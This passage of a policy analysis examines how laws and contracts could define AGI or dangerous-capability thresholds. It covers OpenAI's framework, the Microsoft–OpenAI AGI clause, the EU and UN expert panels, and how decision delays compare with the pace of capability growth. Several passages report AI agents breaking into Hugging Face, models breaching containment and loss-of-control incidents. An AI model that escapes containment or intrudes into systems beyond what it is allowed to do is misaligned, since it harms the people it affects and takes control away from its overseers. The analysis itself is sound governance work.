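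Arithmetic supports the complaint that OpenAI's threshold comes late. In the framework's example, a generation of progress takes four weeks, so three generations will have arrived before the condition is met if "several months" means three, or six if it means six. The other condition, a superhuman research agent, is supposed to give earlier warning, but a model that meets it already outperforms the people who would have to check its work.

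The choice between a twofold and a fivefold threshold matters now because METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it does not show that overall progress has doubled. But it is close enough to twofold that people could argue over whether that threshold has been met, and it is far below fivefold.

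Instead, the post suggests halting when METR's 50% time horizon, measured by an independent body, passes two months. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours. If the horizon is now a working week and continues to double every 3.6 months, it will reach 330 hours in about 11 months. This rule is clearer than OpenAI's, but it needs reliable measurements on tasks that take a person hundreds of hours, and METR does not yet have enough such tasks.

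### Were the narrow thresholds easier to apply?

GPT-6 Astra allows a direct comparison because people applied a narrow threshold and a general one to it in the same week. OpenAI gave a formal answer on hacking and published its evidence. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that the company made no official claim about AGI, although its president, Greg Brockman, personally thought "we're there". Engineers can attack a browser and see whether they get in, but no comparable experiment would have shown OpenAI whether Brockman was right.

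The narrow thresholds were easier partly because less depended on them. OpenAI could resolve every doubt about "many" and "hardened" against itself because doing so meant some delay and stronger safeguards. If it had meant a permanent ban or 20 years in prison, the company would have had strong reason to interpret the same words in its own favor. Its experience is good evidence that narrow thresholds can work for safeguards, but much weaker evidence that they would hold up in a criminal trial.

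A list of narrow abilities can also omit an ability that turns out to matter. OpenAI's framework, for example, has no threshold for groups of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face. A general definition of superintelligence would not have covered that group either, but a threshold based on the number of running agents might have.

The two substitutes work better together. In the EU, compute first determines which models come under the stricter rules. Companies that follow the voluntary code for complying with those rules then agree to define their own levels of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable and keep a model off the market if its risk exceeds those levels. Kyrychenko and colleagues add that several independent evaluators should get free access to the model. The first step is the weak point, because a small copy trained with 6 × 10^24 operations would not come under the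 stricter rules, however well it could hack, unless the Commission noticed and designated it.

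## What happened to the contract that turned on AGI?

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a contract in 2019 under which Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end when AGI was reached. This made a general capability threshold legally binding, with a great deal of money at stake. The companies changed the terms repeatedly and dropped the condition in April 2026, before OpenAI had declared AGI.

### The board's right to declare AGI

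In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in return for a commercial licence and exclusive cloud computing rights. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan at the time to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". According to *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a column in Bangladesh's Daily Star, OpenAI began as a non-profit to build a technology that might bring anything from a golden age to extinction. The limit on the licence kept an investor from owning that technology.

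The 36-page contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract uses the definition in OpenAI's charter almost word for word. But when OpenAI announced the partnership, it described AGI as a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one human. A machine could be a world expert in forty sciences and still be unable to do most paid work, so AI might have met one description years before the other.

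OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. VentureBeat reported that the board had six members and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover a system the board declared to be AGI. The technology commentator M.G. Siegler calls this arrangement a huge conflict of interest, although the board was supposed to consult Microsoft.

The board would also have struggled to use its power to cut off Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Two directors learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media, according to court documents examined by the technology news site GeekWire. A year later the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but over a weekend it prepared a subsidiary to hire Altman and the staff, at an estimated cost of $25 billion. Four days after the dismissal,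 OpenAI announced Altman's return and a new board.

### The $100 billion measure

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, and the companies reportedly agreed on a financial test for AGI that year. The news site The Information reported the test in December 2024, based on documents that OpenAI had given investors. According to a summary of that report quoted by Willison, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the test of outperforming humans at most valuable work.

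Audited accounts make past profits easy to verify, but profits depend on prices, competition and spending as well as on what the AI can do. A company that made $10 billion a year in profit from an ordinary chatbot would reach $100 billion in ten years without improving the chatbot. If a company built a machine that outperformed every living scientist but spent its income on more computers, it might never reach that total. When The Information published its report, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

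The reported wording also loses some of the advantage of using profits, because it concerns what the systems could earn rather than what they have earned. Someone would have had to forecast profits, and the two companies would probably have disagreed. When they negotiated over OpenAI's value in 2025, Microsoft's bankers estimated it at $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's bankers estimated it at $353 billion.

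The measure makes more sense as protection for investors. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). If OpenAI could not declare AGI until it was able to earn investors their maximum return, a declaration would threaten much less of that return.

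The amount might also have risen over time. GeekWire's report on the trial describes a footnote in a Microsoft memo that showed a 20% annual increase from 2025, enough to roughly double Microsoft's return in four years. If the AGI test followed investors' maximum profits, a machine that met one year's figure could have fallen short of the next year's.

### An expert panel without published rules

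By late 2024 the clause was making it harder for OpenAI to raise money. Data Center Dynamics, citing the Financial Times, reported discussions about removing it so that Microsoft could invest more. OpenAI wanted data centres that could cost at least $100 billion, and an investor would hesitate to pay for them if reaching AGI might end its access to the resulting technology.

OpenAI also wanted to remove the limits on investors' profits by restructuring its for-profit arm. Microsoft could block the restructuring under approval rights it had held since 2019, and a large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI finishing it by the end of 2025. This gave Microsoft considerable leverage in negotiating the AGI clause.

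OpenAI (2025) announced the new agreement on 28 October 2025. The company could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The table shows how this affected Microsoft's main rights and what happened to them the following April.

| Microsoft's right | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| To use OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
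| To be the only licensee | Until AGI | Ended |
| To be the only cloud provider for OpenAI's API, through which other software uses its models | Until AGI | Ended |
| To use OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| To receive a share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI, with payments spread over a longer period | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

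The October agreement removed the original clause's main threat to Microsoft by letting it keep using OpenAI's new models until 2032, even after a verified declaration of AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft would still have lost exclusivity, future revenue and access to research methods after such a declaration. The research methods did not include the models' weights or architecture, which Microsoft would have kept.

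Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI itself, which The Decoder reports it had been barred from doing until 2030. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before a declaration of AGI, its models would have limits on computing power, well above what the leading systems of the time had used. Even a contract about AGI therefore relied partly on computing power as a proxy.

The companies never published the panel's members, its criteria or its standard of proof, which can decide a close case on its own. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made clear in a joint podcast that they shared neither a definition of AGI nor a timeline for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* recalls that Altman had already publicly called AGI "not a super useful term", and that Nadella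 had called claiming an AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

The published terms were also unclear about timing. Exclusivity lasted "until AGI", the computing limits applied until OpenAI declared AGI, and revenue sharing continued until the panel verified the declaration. If the panel had taken a year to decide, the three terms could have ended on different dates. The announcement described no way for Microsoft or the panel to raise the question if OpenAI made no declaration.

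### How dates replaced AGI

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion, according to the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). In a joint statement the same day, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. They still did not publish the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether the profit test remained in force.

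The clause lasted another two months. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement in almost identical words. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but up to a total cap. Microsoft would stop sharing its own revenue with OpenAI. Microsoft's licence would last through 2032 but no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could offer all its products through other cloud providers.

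The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from its wording about technology progress that the clause was dead, and Field (2026) reports in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* that both the clause and the panel are gone. The announcement also doesn't mention OpenAI's confidential research methods, so it is unclear whether Microsoft's right to use them still runs through 2030.

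The revenue share is 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and GeekWire cites a report by The Information that payments under the new deal are capped at $38 billion. OpenAI would therefore reach the cap after earning $190 billion in revenue. Reaching it by the end of 2030 would require an average of about $40 billion a year, roughly twice OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The companies can determine whether the cap has been reached from OpenAI's revenue, without asking experts to judge whether its AI matches human intelligence.

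No court interpreted the clause while it was in force. Although AGI was central to OpenAI's mission, the judge in the Musk trial told jurors that "this isn't a technical case", The Information reports. The judge also barred detailed argument about AGI's risks, because the question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

In September 2026, Greg Brockman's personal view was that AGI had arrived. If the October 2025 terms had still applied, Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to know whether this counted as a declaration by OpenAI, but the revenue payments no longer depended on that.

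### Why each side cared about the timing

OpenAI's 2025 revenue was more than $20 billion, so a 20% share comes to about $4 billion a year. If declaring AGI ended the payments, OpenAI would gain from declaring it early and Microsoft would gain from delay. Exclusivity created the same conflict, because OpenAI could sell through more cloud providers once exclusivity ended.

OpenAI also had reasons to wait. It needed Microsoft's money and computers and, until October 2025, its approval to restructure. A disputed declaration could have put all three at risk. The verification panel protected Microsoft from a premature claim, but it could not act if OpenAI achieved AGI and chose not to announce it.

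Disagreement about the future can make such a clause easier to sign. Suppose an exclusive right is worth $1 billion a year for seven years, and each year there is a chance *q* that AGI ends it before that year's payment. Its expected value, in billions of dollars, is

(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + … + (1 − *q*)⁷.

If OpenAI puts *q* at 20% and Microsoft puts it at 5%, OpenAI expects to give up about $3.2 billion and Microsoft expects to receive about $5.7 billion. Both would expect to gain from a deal at any price between those figures. But once both companies think AGI is close, Microsoft will pay much less for the right, and each will have more reason to argue over the definition.

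Fixing the date at 2030 removes that uncertainty because neither company can hasten or delay it. Other investors can also value a right more easily if it ends on a known date than if it ends when an unnamed panel reaches a verdict. Field notes that OpenAI was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which would have made this more important. The drawback is that the new terms do not depend on what the technology can do, so Microsoft's licence will last through 2032 whether OpenAI builds a superintelligence in 2027 or makes no further progress.

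### What a legislature could borrow

The companies could accept that drawback because the clause divided money and access between them. A public safety law, by contrast, protects people who have no part in the negotiations. A fixed date would be easy to enforce, but if the law required safeguards from 2030 and a dangerous system appeared in 2027, those people could be unprotected for three years. Anyone the system harmed could not recover their losses by renegotiating a revenue share.

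Even before April 2026, the clause gave the public little direct protection. It limited Microsoft's rights, but its published terms did not require OpenAI to test an AGI, contain it or delay its release. The public would benefit only if OpenAI's board used the technology more responsibly than Microsoft would have. The companies could also remove the clause without the consent of the people it was supposed to benefit, whereas a legislature would have to vote publicly to repeal a statutory duty.

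The conflict of interest also works differently in public law. Under the contract, Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and the expertise to challenge a premature declaration. When a declaration would bring a ban or costly safeguards, however, the developer and its investors all gain from denying that the system has crossed the line. The people with the most to gain from a declaration may not know the system exists. A public trigger therefore needs someone outside the company who can start an inquiry and demand evidence, a power the October 2025 announcement gave to nobody.

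Legislators could avoid the panel's other weaknesses by publishing the criteria and the standard of proof before any case arises. They could also set a fixed date as a fallback, as the October terms did for research methods. Those terms would have ended Microsoft's right when AGI was verified or after 2030, whichever came first. A law could require developers to submit to testing once their systems reached a stated ability, or from a fixed date if that came sooner. The duty would then begin even if officials never agreed that anyone had built AGI.

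## What can a council of experts decide?

Someone outside the company must be able to ask whether its system has crossed a legal threshold, and a council of experts is an obvious choice. The European Union and the United Nations each appointed one in 2026, and politicians and campaigners have proposed others. These councils can advise governments and sometimes warn them, but politicians or officials make the final decision.

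### Advise, alert, verify or designate

A council that can only advise gives its opinion to a decision-maker, who may ignore it. A council that can raise an alert has more power, because an authority must then consider the matter and decide whether to act. A council with the power to verify confirms or rejects someone else's claim, so it can't act until someone makes one. When a council designates a system or a company, the designation itself brings the legal duties into force.

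Suppose a council suspects that an unreleased model can shut down power grids. If the council can only advise, it can write to a minister, who doesn't have to reply. If it can raise an alert, officials have to open an inquiry or close the case. If it can only verify, it must wait for the developer to report the ability, and the developer may have good reason not to. If it can designate, the developer has to put safeguards in place unless it wins an appeal.

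| Body | Status | What it may do | Who takes the binding decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Appointed June 2026 | Advise and alert; members may also test models for the Commission | European Commission |
| UN scientific panel | Appointed February 2026 | Advise | National governments |
| UK AI Security Institute | In operation | Test models if companies agree, and advise | Ministers and Parliament |
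| Board under the Sanders–Casar bill | Proposed 2026 | Advise | The new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Commission on superintelligence | Proposed in the House of Lords, 2026 | Advise | Parliament |
| Global AGI observatory | Proposed to the UN, 2025 | Warn, with no stated duty on anyone to respond | National governments |
| Microsoft–OpenAI panel | Agreed 2025, dropped 2026 | Verify | The panel, but only after OpenAI declared AGI |

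National testing bodies are in a similar position. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions and found that almost none of the testing bodies there have the power to act on their findings.

### How the EU classifies a model

The EU's AI Act gives experts the most developed formal role, although its threshold does not concern human-level AI. The Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, such as reducing that risk and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training compute passes a set amount, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

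The developer normally starts the process. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. A company planning a large enough training run may therefore have to report a model before it exists. With the notification, it can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. If its arguments fail, the model stays in the class. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

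The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computing power used, test results and the number of registered users. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive. The annex doesn't weight the criteria, which lets officials respond to unforeseen dangers but makes it hard for developers to predict whether their models will qualify.

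The scientific panel can prompt the Commission to act. It has 60 members, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out its procedure. Take the hypothetical small copy from the comparison of compute thresholds, trained with 6 × 10^24 operations and very good at hacking. Because it is below the EU's line, its developer may not have notified anyone. If members of the panel hear about it, the case could go as follows:

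1. The member leading the work, called the rapporteur, wants the developer's test results. At least 20 of the 60 members must support the request, and the rapporteur must show that the panel cannot do its task without them.
2. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, the Commission can demand the documents from the developer.
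3. The rapporteur and two contributors read the documents. Other members may not.
4. At least 31 members vote for a "qualified alert".
5. The AI Office has two weeks to open an inquiry or close the alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when the alert is complete.
6. The Commission decides whether to designate the model. It has no deadline.

To issue an alert, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51, according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can skip the first three steps if public evidence is enough.

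If the council needs confidential documents, at least 28 of the 31 votes must come from members who have not read them. Those members would have to trust three colleagues on the most important evidence. The restriction protects trade secrets, but giving all members a detailed summary would also protect most of them.

The procedure also gives officials several chances to stop a case. The small copy gets designated only if enough members support the request for documents, the AI Office grants it, a majority votes for an alert, the AI Office opens an inquiry and the Commission agrees. If each of these five steps independently had an 80% chance of happening, the copy would be designated only about a third of the time.

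A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. It can also ask the EU's courts to annul the decision. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

### The panel's first six months

The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The panel gained the power to issue alerts on 2 August (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 90*). The Commission reports that the panel held a special meeting in October to discuss incidents in which companies had lost control of their models, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and recursive self-improvement.

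After that meeting the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests covered every case in which a model had breached its containment, any effects in the EU and what the companies had changed since. The source is the European Commission's account of the panel's 23 November meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It mentions neither a qualified alert nor a designation, so both powers were probably still unused in late November.

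That is weak evidence against the system. The alert power was less than four months old, and the AI Office was already investigating the incidents most likely to prompt an alert. The largest models also enter the class through their training compute, without a designation. But nobody yet knows how the Commission would treat an alert it did not want.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the investigation into the incidents has raised questions about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. If it does not, the panel could correctly identify a dangerous model, but the Commission could still lack the power to act until the developer released it.

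Enforcement also depends on staff and cooperation. Before the European Commission's AI Office received its full powers, 40 of its 140 staff members worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In March an official at the office told Bertuzzi (2026) that larger developers had been hesitant to share information. Since August the Commission has been able to demand information and, where necessary, access to models.

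*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. An expert panel that can't check those claims would mostly be assessing the quality of a company's reporting.

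### Who decides in the American and British proposals

The Sanders–Casar bill gives its board only an advisory role. The new department would make the decisions, so a developer would know whom to persuade or sue. If the department ignored a warning from the board, the board could do little more than publish the warning, if the law allowed that.

A narrower US Senate bill, summarised in BillTrack50's *US S2604* (2025), would set up an AGI steering committee in the Department of Defense. Senior defence officials would sit on it and study the path towards AGI, possible military uses and rivals' progress, then report to Congress by January 2027. The committee would close at the end of 2027. The same officials would write a strategy for adopting AGI, so they would be poorly placed to recommend stopping it.

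Under S. 2938, any change to the threshold for an advanced AI system needs a joint resolution of Congress and normally the president's signature. In contrast, the European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold and the criteria in Annex XIII by a delegated act, which needs no vote of approval and takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months.

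Congress would be more accountable for a new threshold than a committee of specialists, but it would have to act each time the technology made the old one obsolete. A compromise would let experts or officials adjust the threshold within preset limits, such as a factor of ten in either direction, and leave larger changes to Congress.

The British draft leaves decisions about precursors to the Home Secretary, and has a criminal court rather than a council decide whether a system is a superintelligence. Each side would choose its own expert witnesses, so a jury might have to decide between two professors who disagree about how a model would fare against the police's computer networks. A standing council could at least give every court the same technical account, although the defence would need the right to challenge it.

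Some members of the House of Lords want a commission to study superintelligence before Parliament legislates. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium on superintelligence would be unenforceable, and supported Baroness Harding's proposal for a commission on the ethical aspects of superintelligence (Hansard, 2026). The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, could run it. The commission would consult experts who disagree, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks superintelligence may be close, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is far off.

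The model for this proposal is the Warnock committee, which examined human embryo research in Britain in the early 1980s and showed that a society can agree on a limit before science reaches it. Lord Hunt told the Lords that the committee had proposed a 14-day limit on experiments when researchers could keep embryos alive for only two days. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990 and created an authority to license the research.

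The 14-day rule was easy to check because any laboratory can count days. A rule on superintelligence would lack that advantage. An AI commission could recommend a line that is almost as easy to check, such as a ban on research stages that no person has approved. If it recommended a ban on machines "more intelligent than humans", whoever enforced the ban would have to decide which machines met that description. Lord Clement-Jones reminded the House that one of its committees had recommended the Warnock approach to AI eight years earlier, without success.

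### The UN panel and the AGI panel

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 members and can publish assessments, but it cannot compel companies to open their models or governments to adopt its conclusions. Its co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist, told the Assembly in June 2026 that the panel's independence had been contentious during the negotiations. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records her saying that governments should read the panel's report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because agreement among 40 people pulls a text towards the centre.

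Requiring all 40 members to accept a finding helps when a council has to persuade governments that distrust one another, since the finding is then hard to dismiss as one country's opinion. The EU's simple-majority rule suits warnings much better, because a single sceptic could delay a warning that needed everyone's agreement.

In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Glenn (2026) quotes the other co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on how hard it was for the panel to agree. The panel had no working group on AGI. Bengio said that most members worried more about present harms and concentrated power, and that both industry-affiliated members and ordinary academics resisted what they considered hypothetical. The panel's first report would mention deception by AI but not loss of control as a plausible consequence.

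After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief in September. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. The panel changed its emphasis within months of the incident, which suggests it is willing to follow evidence. The timing is discouraging, though, for anyone who hopes that a consensus body will warn of a danger before the first incident.

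An earlier group with a similar place in UN politics proposed more powerful institutions. The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an association of former presidents of the Assembly, convened an expert panel on AGI under Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, a think tank. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) summarises the panel's May 2025 report. The panel thought AGI might arrive within the decade and asked for a special session of the General Assembly, a global observatory, a certification system, and consideration of a UN convention and an international agency.

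Each proposal involves a different power. The observatory would follow AGI research and give governments early warnings. The certification system would verify that an AGI is secure, under control, not deceptive and aligned with human values. Engineers can check parts of the security claim by attacking the system. Alignment with human values is much harder to certify because UN members disagree about which values a machine should follow and no accepted test exists. The agency might eventually designate systems, but the panel asked only for a study of whether to create it.

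The observatory could start work without settling what AGI is. It could publish the length of tasks that AI can complete, the share of AI research done by machines and the number of serious incidents. If it also had to announce the arrival of AGI, it would need to interpret the panel's definition of AGI as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across "a broad range of tasks". In slides from May 2026, Glenn acknowledges that some people think AI has already met a similar definition.

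Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Finland and Norway lead a proposal for an international monitor, and that 20 other countries have signed it and the EU supports it. The US government opposes international regulation of AI, and without American cooperation, a monitor would have to rely mainly on published information about most of the leading models.

### An insurer, a virus and a recession

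Outside AI, expert bodies have decided when something crossed a threshold, with mixed success. In December 2014 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of American regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, designated the insurer MetLife as systemically important, although the council's own insurance expert voted against it. A federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, overturned the decision in March 2016 in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. She faulted how the council had reached its decision, but did not rule that MetLife was harmless. The council's own guidance called for assessing how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but the council had assumed that MetLife was in distress and considered what would follow. It had also refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife.

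The World Health Organization's emergency committee on the new coronavirus could only advise. When it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, its members disagreed about whether the outbreak was already an international emergency. The committee recommended meeting again within days and suggested that the organisation consider an intermediate level of alert, because it found a yes-or-no declaration too restrictive. On 30 January, when China had reported 7,711 confirmed cases, the committee advised a declaration and the Director-General made one the same day. The declaration did not oblige governments to follow the organisation's recommendations.

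The Business Cycle Dating Committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, decides when recessions in the United States began and ended. On 1 December 2008 it announced that economic activity had peaked in December 2007. By then the recession had lasted a year and the bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed. The committee waits until it has enough data to avoid revising its dates later. The delay does little harm, because historians and economists are the main users of the dates and no emergency programme begins automatically when the committee declares a recession.

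If safeguards depended on its verdict, a council on AI could not wait as long as the recession committee does. It could issue provisional findings and withdraw them if better evidence arrived, so deciding early would put its reputation at less risk. The MetLife case suggests that the council should follow its published method closely, because a company may win in court over a departure from that method without proving that its system is safe. An intermediate level, which the health committee wanted, could also help, since members who would not support a designation might still support temporary safeguards.

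### What a council would need

To be useful, a council needs access to models before release. Companies keep their most capable systems in-house for weeks or months, and may use them for their own research throughout. The UK AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models by January 2026, but only under voluntary agreements. Lord Tarassenko wanted the government to consider making access compulsory. The council also needs its own engineers and computing power, because without them it can examine only the tests that the developer chose to run.

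Council members must be free to reach conclusions that displease AI companies or the government. The EU forbids members of its expert panel to work for AI providers or have contracts with them that could affect their independence, and it publishes the members' declarations of interest. Its safeguards against official pressure are weaker. Members serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew, and the AI Office and another Commission department provide the secretariat. Members are paid for tasks the AI Office requests, but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. Appointing members for one longer, non-renewable term and paying them the same for alerts as for requested tasks would correct much of this weakness.

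The law should also state how sure the council has to be. "Reason to suspect" is enough to open an inquiry but too little for a ban. A legislature could attach a different standard, deadline and right of appeal to each step, as in this example:

| Step | Standard of proof | Deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Reason to suspect a dangerous ability | Officials answer within 14 days | None, since the developer has no new duty |
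| Temporary safeguards | At least a 10% chance that the system has the ability | Decision within 7 days; safeguards lapse after 60 | Quick review by a judge, with safeguards in force meanwhile |
| Designation | More likely than not | Decision within 60 days | Full appeal on the evidence and the procedure |

The numbers are only illustrations, but the law needs to say what happens if the council misses its deadline. In this example the temporary safeguards lapse, which benefits the developer and may tempt it to deliver documents late. The law could pause the deadline while the developer owes the council evidence. For a very dangerous ability, legislators might prefer to keep the safeguards in force until the council decides, although the council would then have less reason to hurry.

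An appeal court should not have to repeat all the tests. It could check whether the council followed its rules, considered the developer's evidence and gave reasons that support its conclusion. If new evidence appeared, the council could reconsider the case, as the EU allows after six months. That is a long wait for a small company whose only product is restricted, and a developer that has removed the dangerous ability should be able to apply sooner.

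### Capture, disagreement and value judgements

Critics of expert councils worry about capture, in which a council comes to serve the interests it should judge. AI companies fund much of the field and employ many of the people who understand the newest models. Excluding everyone with such ties would make a council more independent but less knowledgeable. A council can keep most of that knowledge by hearing from company scientists without giving them a vote. The EU panel can already hold public-interest hearings of this kind. Three members can ask for one, and the conclusions must be public.

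A council can also be dominated by one school of thought. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU panel and belonged to the AGI panel of 2025. If all three issued the same warning, it would not amount to three fully independent opinions, though the overlap does not make their conclusions wrong. A council's warnings will be harder to dismiss if it deliberately includes informed sceptics, as Lord Tarassenko's list of experts does.

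Disagreement is a more basic difficulty. If Hinton and LeCun cannot agree on whether superintelligence is near, adding 58 colleagues will not establish who is right. A larger group helps when its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of 60 experts has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, the chance that a majority of at least 31 is right is about 93%. But if they all rely on the same misleading company test, they will tend to be wrong together, and the vote will add little information beyond the test. Spending money on a second test may therefore improve the verdict more than spending it on more members.

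Narrower questions also reduce disagreement. Two experts who disagree about whether a model is "generally intelligent" may agree that it broke into a particular network in 12 hours without help. The council can publish the vote and the minority's reasons, as the Warnock committee published its members' dissents. A 31–29 vote would then be enough for an inquiry, but legislators could require a larger majority, such as 40 of 60, for a designation with severe consequences.

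The objection about values is harder to answer with procedure. A council might estimate a 5% chance that a system has a dangerous ability. If missing a dangerous system is nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the formula for choosing a duty gives a cut-off of 10%, and the system stays unrestricted. If missing it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1%, and the system needs restrictions. The experts' evidence is the same in both cases. A computer scientist has no more authority than anyone else to decide how many lost medical advances would balance a small risk of catastrophe.

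Legislators can take most of that choice away from the council by setting the cut-off themselves and asking experts only for a probability and the reasons behind it. The experts will still have to make some value judgements, such as which failures count as serious and which dangers to investigate first, but they can state these openly, and Parliament or Congress can overrule them. The law also has to state who gets the benefit of the doubt when the council's estimate spans the cut-off, for example when it runs from 3% to 20% and the cut-off is 10%. Otherwise the experts will have to make that political decision themselves.

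## Would the declaration come in time, and what are the alternatives?

Even a council with clear instructions needs time, and AI keeps improving while its members deliberate. If the best system's result on some measure doubles every *d* months and a decision takes *t* months, the result grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*).

If the length of task the best system can do doubles every four months and a decision takes six months, that length grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, before the council rules. If the council takes up a case when the best system can do 40-hour tasks, it will rule when the best system can do 113-hour tasks.

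Four months is a realistic figure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that time horizons doubled every 131 days for models since 2023, and every 89 days for models since 2024. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks leading models could do with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months. Two later models did much better than that trend predicted.

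| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in one month | Growth in six months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tasks | 4.7 months | 1.2 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| METR's tasks, models since 2023 | 131 days | 1.2 times | 2.6 times | 6.9 times |
| The example above | 4 months | 1.2 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| METR's tasks, models since 2024 | 89 days | 1.3 times | 4.1 times | 17 times |

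A late ruling still applies to the system it names, but by then the company may have a stronger one. If each successor needed its own six-month case, the law would always lag behind the newest system. A designation could extend automatically to any later model from the same company that does at least as well on the same tests.

That would not reach other developers, including those that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI found that the open-weight model that was best at hacking, released in June 2026, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models. If the council took six months to decide, an open-weight model about as good at hacking as the one it was assessing might already be available.

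Officials can allow for the delay by starting early. If the length of task that systems can do grows by a factor of 2.8 during the delay, officials need to start when systems can do tasks of about 35 hours to finish before any can do 100-hour tasks. If the doubling time falls to two months, the factor becomes 8 and they need to start at 12.5 hours. A lower starting point covers more systems that will never be dangerous, but shorter tasks are easier to test. METR's January 2026 task set could have supported a cut-off of 12.5 hours but not one of 100, because its results above 16 hours were unreliable.

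Someone also has to measure a model before a case can begin. METR has limited capacity, and in mid-2026 it had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Estimates can also change when the tests do. When METR revised its tasks and testing software in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Under a law with a three-hour cut-off, GPT-5 would have moved from below it to above it without any change to the model.

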